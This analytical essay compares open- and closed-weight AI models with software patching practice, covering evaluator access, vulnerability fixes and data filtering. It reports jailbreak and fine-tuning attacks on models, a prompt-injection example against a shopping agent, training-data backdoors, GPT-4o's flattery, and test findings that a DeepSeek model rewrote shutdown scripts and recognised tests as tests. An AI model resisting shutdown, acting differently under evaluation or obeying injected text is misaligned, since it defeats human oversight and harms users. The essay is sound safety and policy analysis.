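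The underlying weakness is that developers still decide how much access to give. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for their work. A developer can therefore reduce the access it gives from one year to the next, except to models whose weights it has already released.

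### Does restricting access make AI less safe?

One argument for open release is that restrictions reduce the number of people who can check a model but don't stop those who want to misuse one. Gomes adds that people who can't get what they want through supervised services will turn to smuggled chips, offshore companies or models on their own machines, where nobody can audit them.

The evidence for this last claim is mixed. In 2025 American prosecutors broke up a smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. But public tools often have a host that can watch how people use them even when an employer can't. So the survey shows that workplace bans are hard to enforce, but not that misuse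 moves out of everyone's sight.

The argument about checking is stronger, although the number of people with access matters less than what they can do with it. Few people can afford to run the largest open models, and fewer still know how to study their internal activity. It is also disputed whether more readers find more faults in ordinary software. Open weights matter mainly because scientists can study a model without the developer's permission. They can choose a subject the developer would rather avoid, publish without sending the company a draft, and let critics repeat the work.

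An embedded evaluator has almost the opposite strengths. Six people with training records and access to staff can investigate an incident that thousands of outsiders with the weights would never hear about. But readers may be unable to check the result, as the British committee found. So open and embedded inspection complement each other more than they compete. A closed developer could fill much of the remaining gap by giving academics deeper access, including the right to retrain a copy of the model on the company's machines and publish what they find.

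### Does research on open models apply to closed ones?

Attacks developed on open models have often worked on closed ones too, so open research can help make the most capable closed models safer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the weights of small open models to search for strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. When they tried the strings on closed models, the success rate reached 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. One of the open models had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable. Researchers who find a weakness using an open model still have to test a closed model to know how serious the weakness is there.

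Retraining attacks can also work on closed models. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of both Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could retrain the OpenAI model because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through its service. The attack took ten examples and cost less than 20 cents.

Results about defences have been less consistent. Anthropic and the British institute both found that filtering training data could reduce harmful abilities while keeping useful ones. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that a version of filtering tested on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective. If a defence can work on one open model and fail on another, it may also fail on a closed model with a different design and training data.

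Research tools seem to carry over better than specific findings. For example, sparse autoencoders break down a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often recognise as concepts. In 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to EleutherAI's open Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. By mid-2024, Anthropic had used it on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI had used it on GPT-4. Open weights gave people outside the large companies a far better chance to contribute to this progress or learn how the method works. They were not essential to it, since Anthropic had been developing the same method on a small model of its own.

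### How long the skills and tools last

A published model remains available for research long after better ones have replaced it. Several years after GPT-2's release, scientists were still using it to work out how language models process sentences. Tools and training built around old models can therefore survive even if developers stop publishing new models.

Researchers can also use skills they learned on open models to inspect closed ones. Goodfire studied R1 as an outside group in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI invited it to examine models that the public could not download. Anthropic says evaluators need, among other things, independence and expertise in testing advanced models. Open weights help people gain that expertise without working for the companies they may later have to evaluate.

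Old models lose their relevance sooner than the skills researchers learn from studying them. As long as open models trail closed ones by only a few months, outsiders can study abilities close to the most advanced. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights and nobody took their place, that gap would grow with each new generation. Researchers could keep refining their tools on Kimi K3 but could not use it to study a danger that appears only in more capable models. They would need access to those models, and the companies that owned them would decide who got it.

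## How fast have security patches reached users of open and closed software?

Security patches have reached users fastest where one organisation could install them itself, whether or not the software was open source. Open-source developers have often written fixes at least as quickly as the makers of closed software. But an open-source project usually publishes its fix and relies on other people to install it, and some never do.

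A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal data or take over a computer. A patch protects a user only after someone discovers the flaw, a programmer writes a fix, the developer releases it, and the user installs it. Publishing the source code affects each of these stages differently.

### Why openness might make no difference

Open code helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out exactly.

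He started from a standard result about testing. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and each later one takes longer. If bug i appears at a rate Eᵢ, the chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt). Adding up the bugs that remain gives a failure rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. As a rule of thumb, a program needs about 10,000 hours of testing before it can run for 10,000 hours without failing.

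Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug five times harder to find. Defenders who test for 10,000 hours find only what they would have found in 2,000 hours with the code, so they leave behind a bug that would take someone with the code about 2,000 hours to find. Attackers don't have the code either, so they need about 10,000 hours to find it, the same as if the code had been open.

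Keeping source code secret would help if defenders could read it and attackers couldn't. A company's own testers can read it, but Anderson thought that tens of thousands of outside testers without the code would soon do far more testing in total, which would outweigh the insiders' advantage.

### Where the assumptions fail

The argument assumes that a program has enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, that the bugs are unrelated, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson did not think real software met these conditions, and he spent much of the paper on the exceptions.

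A small program may have too few bugs for the averages to hold. Bugs are also often related, so finding one leads to others. For about 20 years, for example, banks protected cash machine PINs with processors that few outsiders studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, people soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Attackers concentrate their search on recently added code, where most bugs are, and having the source makes it easier to see which parts are new. Some attackers are unusually determined. When Sky encrypted the television channel that showed Star Trek in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could not legally subscribe worked hard to break the encryption.

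The assumption that fixes are immediate is the least realistic. IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported it. Customers also delay installing patches, because a patch can break an important system. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used published flaws that already had a patch.

Chance also favours the attacker, who needs only one bug. Suppose a program has a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that they include the attacker's bug is only 0.1%.

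The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that publishing a patch could do more harm than good if attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws. The patch barely improves a program that still has many other flaws, but attackers can learn from it how to break into every unpatched copy. Andy Ozment disagreed after studying OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, where he found signs that people do rediscover the same flaws.

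### How long flaws go unnoticed

Flaws in public code can go unnoticed for years. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. It estimated each flaw's minimum age from when the lines altered by the fix had last been changed. In half of the projects, the median flaw was more than 438 days old. A third of flaws overall were more than three years old, and one had survived for more than 21 years. Severe flaws lasted about as long as minor ones. The study included no closed software, whose history outsiders can't normally see.

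Someone may also plant a flaw deliberately. For years, one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on many of the servers that installed that version.

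Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no role in XZ Utils, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the compromised version was released. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two popular forms of Linux, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

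Freund could investigate without anyone's permission because the code was open. But reading the public repository would not have revealed the whole attack, because Jia Tan had disguised the malicious program as test data and included the step that activated it only in the release package. Freund also needed a good deal of luck to discover the attack.

Closed software has had similar attacks. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a closed network management program made by SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates. The security company FireEye, itself a customer, discovered the backdoor about nine months after the first infected update. An outsider caught the problem in both cases. Two cases are too few to tell whether open or closed software is easier to infiltrate.

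### Who fixes flaws faster

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that open-source vendors released patches sooner than closed-source ones. It combined records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, with those of the website SecurityFocus. Publicly disclosing a flaw also made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that patch times also depended on how many other vendors shared the flaw, even if those vendors sold to different markets.

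Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, found less difference between open and closed software. He took 17 widely used programs and checked which of their published vulnerabilities still had no patch at the end of February 2009. The median was 17.6% for open-source programs and 30.4% for closed ones, but the closed programs varied enormously:

| Program | Source code | Vulnerabilities without a patch |
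|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 66% |
| Firefox 2 | Open | 20% |
| Microsoft Office 2003 | Closed | 4% |
| OpenOffice 2 | Open | 21% |
| Windows XP | Closed | 31% |
| Mac OS X 10.2 | Closed | 7% |
| Debian 3.1 | Open | 14% |

Microsoft made six of the nine closed programs, so the median for closed software mostly reflects one company. Apple and Oracle left smaller shares of their flaws unpatched than the typical open-source project. Microsoft prioritized severe flaws, so its high percentages of unpatched flaws somewhat overstate the danger. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy matters more than whether its code is open. He did not measure how long patches took, because the database he used had unreliable publication dates.

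Li and Paxson measured timing, but only for open-source software. Developers had written a fix for 78.8% of the flaws by the day the flaws became public. About a quarter of the rest still had no fix 30 days later. An earlier study by Stefan Frei found that about 30% of Windows vulnerabilities had no patch at disclosure, compared with 21% of the open-source flaws. The open-source figures make projects look faster than they were, because Li and Paxson found their cases by looking for fixes and so left out any flaw that nobody ever fixed.

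Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of security patches failed to fix the vulnerability completely and about 5% caused new problems. An incomplete fix typically took another six months to correct. Users therefore have a reason to wait before installing a patch, although waiting leaves them exposed.

### Between the fix and its release

Open-source projects often reveal a fix before users can install it. More than half of the flaws that Li and Paxson studied had a fix in the public code over a week before the project announced the vulnerability. An attacker who watched the code could find the flaw and exploit it before users had the patch.

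*How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) showed how outsiders could spot security fixes in the Firefox browser's public code before they were released. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, kept reports of security bugs private, but its public notes on code changes linked to those reports. If a note linked to a report that outsiders could not open, the change was probably a security fix. The paper recommended keeping security fixes secret until they were ready for release.

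Makers of closed software can more easily keep a fix secret until release, since nobody outside sees their code. That advantage ends on the day of release, when attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what changed.

Secrecy also favours people with good connections. One example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library (a package of ready-made code) that many websites use to encrypt traffic. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, a Google employee found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its servers that day. Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. The internet companies CloudFlare and Akamai also received private warnings and patched early. The Linux distributor Ubuntu and the equipment makers Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw only when it became public on 7 April.

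A Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, had independently found the same flaw on 2 April, so publication could hardly have waited much longer. This rediscovery is one clear exception to Rescorla's assumption that people rarely rediscover flaws.

### Installing the Heartbleed patch

Heartbleed was simple to exploit. An attacker sent a server a short message, claimed that it was much longer, and asked the server to send it back. The server filled the rest of its reply with up to 64 kilobytes from its own memory, which could include passwords or secret keys. The patch made the server ignore any message shorter than its stated length.

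Between 24% and 55% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. Every site in the top 500 was safe within 48 hours, but 11.5% of secure sites in the top million were still vulnerable at that point. This share fell quickly for about two weeks, then levelled off, and was still 3.1% in early June. The true figures were slightly higher, because the scanner missed some vulnerable machines.

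All these sites had access to the same free patch, so the differences between them must have come from the people running them. Durumeric and colleagues found that ten networks, mostly belonging to hosting and cloud companies, contained more than half of the internet's vulnerable secure servers. When a few of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all secure servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% within a day.

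The researchers also tested whether a reminder would help. Three weeks after disclosure, they began contacting the operators of machines that were still vulnerable, in two waves so that they could compare the groups. Operators they had contacted were 47% more likely to patch than those not yet contacted, so some of the delay must have come from ignorance or inattention rather than from a decision that patching was too risky.

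Installing the patch did not undo earlier thefts. A site whose secret key might have leaked also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file used to verify the site's identity. Only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those that did kept the old key, which made the replacement pointless.

### Flaws inside other software

Users can't easily patch a library if they don't know they have it. Most software includes libraries that other people maintain, and those libraries often include others. After a library's developers release a fix, users of a program that includes the library aren't safe until the program's maker adopts the new version.

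Many security patches never reach users. *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula et al., 2017) studied about 4,600 software projects and found that 81.5% kept outdated libraries. Projects often kept the old version even after a security flaw was announced. Developers said they had not known about the new version, did not consider the update important, or did not think updating was their job.

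Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, an open-source library that a huge number of business programs written in Java use to record what they do. An attacker could take over a server just by getting it to record a particular line of text. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, and the volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix about two weeks later. That fix was incomplete, so they released more versions before the end of December.

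Installing the patches took far longer. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel set up to investigate major incidents, reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell. Much of the work in such cases is finding the affected programs. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

Later counts suggest that Log4Shell has become much less common but has not disappeared. The security company Veracode examined about 38,000 applications in late 2023 and reported that 38% used vulnerable versions of Log4j. Most of these had old versions with other flaws, and only 2.8% of all the applications examined were still open to Log4Shell. In 2024 another company, Sonatype, found that 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, three years after a free fix became available.

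### Who controls the updates

Closed software can have the same problem with shared code. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tracked the patching of 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. One of these flaws affected both Flash Player and Adobe Reader, because Reader included code for playing Flash files. Adobe made both programs, which were closed, but it distributed their updates through separate channels and users patched them at different rates, as Schneier on Security's *Research on Patch Deployment* explains. A computer could therefore have a patched copy of the code in one program and a vulnerable copy in the other.

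The study also found that people patched programs with automatic updates significantly sooner. Web browsers allow a clearer comparison because their makers chose different ways of updating them. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei used Google's server logs to see which versions people were running three weeks after an update came out. Chrome, which Google builds mainly from open-source code, updated itself without prompting users, and 97% of them had the new version. Firefox, which is open source, prompted users first and reached 85%. The closed browsers Safari and Opera reached 53% and 24%, and Opera users had to reinstall the whole browser. Duebendorfer worked for Google, so the comparison was not independent, but the ranking fits how much effort it took to update each browser.

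Automatic updating has its own dangers, because a central channel spreads mistakes and attacks as efficiently as repairs. Dumitraș (2015), who worked on the study of Windows programs, points out that developers have to keep the period of exposure short without breaking other software that depends on the program. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. SolarWinds's customers received the backdoor through official updates.

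Android is an example of open code without a central channel for updates. Google publishes most of Android's code for anyone to use. Phone manufacturers adapt it to their own devices, and mobile networks may test the result before it reaches customers. A security fix from Google has to go through the same steps, and any company involved can delay it or choose not to pass it on.

In 2015, Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice of Cambridge University analysed data from about 20,000 Android devices and found that, on average, 87% were exposed to at least one known critical vulnerability. Their research group's summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *87% of Android devices insecure because manufacturers fail to provide security updates*, credits Google with reducing many of the risks but says it could do only so much while most devices weren't getting updates from their manufacturers. The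 researchers hoped that publishing a score for each manufacturer would shame the slow ones into improving.

Apple had no such chain, because it made both the iPhone and its closed operating system and could send updates straight to its customers. Google could do the same with Chrome, despite publishing most of the code, because it controlled the version that people installed. Direct updates therefore did not require closed code. Openness did contribute to Android's problem, because the code's licence let manufacturers create versions that Google could not update. This fragmentation became dangerous because Google left updates to the manufacturers.

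### More discoveries than maintainers can handle

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws in software. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. More than 99% of them did not yet have a patch. AI can therefore find flaws faster than maintainers patch them, although the unpatched share was so high partly because people had to check the reports before sending them and many maintainers had only just received them.

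Bad reports also take up maintainers' time, because a small team has to read each one before rejecting it. In January 2026 the curl project, which maintains an open-source data transfer tool installed on billions of devices, stopped paying people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI.

AI can also write fixes. Google said in October 2025 that its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Maintainers still have to review these contributions, and the XZ Utils backdoor gave them good reason to be wary of unfamiliar contributors who offer help.

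In the earlier example of a million well-hidden bugs, a million hours of searching gave defenders a 0.1% chance of finding any particular one. If AI let them do the equivalent of a billion hours, the chance would rise to 63%. But attackers can use AI too, and a patch protects users only once they install it, so slow installation becomes more dangerous as bugs become easier to find.

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of commercial software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to provide more detail within 72 hours. They must file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Volunteers who don't sell their software are exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties. A company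 that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written.

Before the law passed, some security experts objected that these reports would give governments a list of unpatched flaws, which officials might leak or exploit. The worry has some basis, since Anderson wrote that the US government preferred to hear about certain vulnerabilities first so that its agencies could use them for a while. But the duty to report covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which limits the extra risk. A larger weakness is that reporting a flaw does not give an unpaid maintainer more time to fix it.

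### Update channels that lasted for years

The way a developer first set up updates has often limited patching long afterwards. Firefox already checked with Mozilla for updates, so Mozilla could improve the process fairly easily, and in 2012 it began installing updates silently. Google had no equivalent route to most Android phones. In 2017 it redesigned Android to separate the code for particular chips from the rest of the system, which made updates less work for manufacturers. In 2019 it began updating some parts of the system directly through its app store. By then Android phones had been on sale for 11 years, and older phones mostly did not benefit from either change.

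Google had known about the problem for years but could not solve it alone, because manufacturers pay for updates to old phones while most of the benefit goes to customers who have already bought them. By the time the danger was obvious, many companies had built their products and budgets around Android's original arrangement.

Smaller design decisions can have similar effects. Hardly anyone used the OpenSSL feature that contained the Heartbleed flaw, so turning it off would have been a quick remedy. But OpenSSL had no setting for this, and operators had to rebuild the library to remove the feature. Durumeric and colleagues also found the flaw in 74 types of device and software package, including printers and security cameras, whose owners may never think of updating them. A device with no update channel gets fixed only if its owner updates it, and the same is true of a downloaded copy of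 an AI model's weights.

The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent this in future products. Manufacturers will usually have to provide security updates for at least five years and, where appropriate, turn on automatic installation by default. These requirements start in December 2027 and generally don't apply to products already on the market, so millions of older devices will keep the update channel they shipped with.

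## Can a dangerous model be patched as software is?

Only some of a dangerous model's faults can be patched as software is. Users have a reason to install a software patch because it protects them. A patch against misuse restrains the user instead, and anyone who has downloaded the model can avoid it by keeping the old weights. The host of a closed model can impose a fix on every customer within days. For open models, the most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which the developer has to do before release.

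### Who wants the fix?

A flaw in ordinary software usually endangers the organisation that runs it or that organisation's customers. As Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, point out, a flaw in a model's safeguards can endanger people who have never used the model. Whether users want a fix depends on the kind of fault:

| Fault | Example | Victim | Does the user want a fix? |
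|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A model writes insecure code | The user and their customers | Yes |
| Hidden backdoor | A secret phrase makes a model behave maliciously | The user | Yes |
| Hijacking by malicious text | Hidden instructions on a web page make a shopping agent buy a more expensive product | The user | Yes |
| Misuse | A model helps someone plan an attack | Other people | The misuser does not |

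The history of software patching applies only to the first three. Reminders made server operators 47% more likely to install the Heartbleed patch because installing it was in their interest, but a reminder gives a criminal no reason to install a patch that makes a model less useful for crime.

Suppose a million people have downloaded an open model, and 100 of them use it for crime. If the model has a fault that endangers its users, a fix that 99% of them install protects 990,000 people. But if the fault is that the model helps criminals, a fix that 99% install might not prevent any crimes, because all 100 criminals could be among the 10,000 people who don't install it.

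That is the worst case, since some misusers are careless or impulsive and will use whatever version they find first. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that even safeguards that are trivial to disable can prevent accidents and hinder unsophisticated misusers. Such safeguards do little to stop a determined misuser.

### Why models are harder to repair

Even when users want a fix, the developer may not be able to make a reliable one. Most software patches change a few lines of code, but nobody can find the equivalent lines in a model's weights. According to Zingg and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to remove a fault is unreliable and sometimes only makes the fault harder to detect. The surest remedy is to train a new model from scratch, which costs too much to do for every fault. Even a new model may produce unsafe answers, because it generates new text each time.

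Backdoors are especially hard to detect. An attacker may need to plant only a few documents in the training data, which is too large for anyone to check thoroughly. Programs that look for backdoors in finished models often work, but they miss some kinds. Even if a developer publishes all the data, outsiders can't confirm that the published weights came from it, because training a model twice in the same way produces different weights.

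A backdoor is easier to deal with when it comes in a tampered copy of a popular model, posted on a website that looks genuine. Users can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the original's and download the real model instead.

The software record probably makes patching AI models look easier than it is, even for faults that users want to fix, because it mostly measures how quickly people install a patch that works.

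### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

A host can correct a model by retraining it, changing the filters and instructions around it, or going back to an earlier version. OpenAI tried changing the model's instructions before withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

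OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined to cause the problem. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI released the update after automated test results looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery.

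The correction took about five days from the start of the launch:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began releasing the update and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of watching how people used the model and reading their feedback, the company concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

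Users did much of the work of detecting ChatGPT's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. Someone who gets a model to help with a crime is unlikely to report it, so the host has to find that kind of fault through its own monitoring and testing.

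Reverting to the previous version also worked because that version did not have the fault to the same degree. Reverting would not have removed a dangerous ability that both versions shared. OpenAI would have needed retraining or filters for that, and retraining takes longer than changing a prompt.

### The drawbacks of central fixes

A host can introduce a fault as quickly as it can remove one. OpenAI intended the GPT-4o update as an improvement, and had made several major changes to the model's personality and helpfulness over the preceding year. xAI similarly caused Grok's outburst by adding an instruction to a system prompt.

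Hosts can also move customers to a different model without asking them. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. It has since promised to explain even small changes, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a launch, and to let volunteers try some updates early. None of these promises gives customers the right to keep the old version.

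Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using that version after its developer releases an update. This is useful to a hospital that has spent months testing one version, since an unexpected update could invalidate its tests. But it also lets someone misusing the model refuse a safety fix.

### What a provider's filters contribute

Most users of a hosted model never see how it behaves without its filters. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested one model with and without its filters. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no say over the findings.

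The figures for rewriting shutdown scripts, 40% without guardrails and 12% with them, come from the assessment. Concordia AI advises caution about these results because the model often recognised tests of this type as tests and may act differently in real use. It also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or act covertly for long periods. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a similar finding by a Chinese AI safety group, which said DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

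Hardly any users want a model that resists being switched off, so a company that downloads such a model has reason to add its own filters. If it doesn't, the likely causes are cost and ignorance, as when companies are late to patch software.

Filters against misuse are different, because the person they are meant to stop may be the one running the model. Concordia's testers also tried jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, and adapted them as they went. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points and helped most with biological risks. But a person who wants dangerous biological help from a downloaded copy will leave those guardrails off, and can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model itself.

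### How a correction reaches derivative models

When the developer of an open model corrects it, existing derivatives aren't corrected automatically. The people who made them have to repeat their changes on the new weights. Compressing a model again is fairly mechanical, but fine-tuning it again requires the original training examples and a new round of testing.

A correction may have to pass through several developers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example is IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants. Other developers had made 18 of these directly from it, five by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. Only two of the 18 had derivatives of their own, but the family extended over five generations.

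If half of the developers at each step passed on a correction, a model four steps from the original would have a one in 16 chance of receiving it. Most corrections would have fewer steps to pass through, though. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads went to models that developers had altered in two or more rounds.

The owner of a derivative model may also struggle to find out whether a fault affects their model. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that software had generated at least part of the documentation for about 30% of derivatives.

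Licences are an unreliable way to make people pass on fixes. About 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, usually a looser one, and sometimes in apparent breach of the original. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the same agreement. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often moved to one without such a condition. A clause requiring people to adopt safety fixes could disappear in the same way.

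Laufer and colleagues did not measure whether fixes spread, and there seems to be no direct study of how long a corrected model takes to reach its derivatives. The closest evidence concerns software that uses open models. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied 323 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases to see what had changed:

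| | AI models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with at least one change | 14% | 38% |
| Changes that added something | 89% | 38% |
| Changes that removed something | 8% | 23% |
| Changes that replaced one item with another | 3% | 0.4% |
| Changes that updated to a new version | Not counted | 39% |

Projects tended to add new models and leave the old ones in place. Where the number of models grew, it typically doubled. The most frequently added model was a version of BERT, which Google released in 2018.

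These figures may understate how far corrections spread. A program that loads a model from Hugging Face by name normally fetches the current version, unless the programmer specifies an older one. If a developer published a correction under the same name, some programs would load it without any change that Banyongrakkul and colleagues would have counted. The correction would not reach offline copies or derivatives under other names.

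Researchers are also trying to make derivatives easier to repair. *Safety Direction Adapter*, a 2026 paper, proposes a patch that companies can apply, without further training, to a model someone else has fine-tuned. It is meant for organisations that reuse other people's models without repeating the original safety training. Such a patch could make repairs much cheaper for companies that want them, and hosting companies could apply it for all their customers at once. However, someone misusing a private copy would still have no reason to install it.

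### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers can avoid having to distribute a patch if the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint study by the British institute, EleutherAI and Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents related to dangerous biology from the training data of some of them.

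A program first searched every document for words on a list. More than 90% passed, and the strictest version of the filter removed the rest. Another version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on fairly harmless questions that experts had written as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

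To test whether someone could restore the missing knowledge, the researchers retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Filtering's tenfold advantage over defences added after training comes from this test. According to the UK AI Security Institute, people can undo current defences added after training in minutes.

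Models derived from a filtered model also inherit its protection. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary text, the models did not regain the missing knowledge, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid the rival defences. A company that adapts a filtered model for harmless work therefore passes on the safeguard automatically, whereas it would have to choose to adopt a later correction.

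### The limits of filtering

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied documents. The model may add less when the person already has the information, though it could still help them understand it.

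O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone equipped to retrain a model briefly could probably afford to train it for longer. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good material. The fairly harmless dataset and questions used in their field cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to obtain. But nobody knows how much of it a misuser would need.

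Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about broad fields of knowledge and narrow behaviours. Filtering has not reliably stopped models from producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, perhaps because neither requires many precise facts. It would probably not stop a model from rewriting its shutdown script either.

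Filtering out knowledge of hacking would also make a model less useful to defenders, who need to know how attacks work to find and fix flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists abilities of this kind as an unsolved problem for filtering. The success with biology may therefore not carry over to cyberattacks, where open models are already only months behind closed ones.

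### Stronger versions of the same idea

Later experiments suggest that developers could make filtering more precise and harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology.

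The largest model trained on filtered data had 1.8 billion parameters. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which eases the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse to discuss it.

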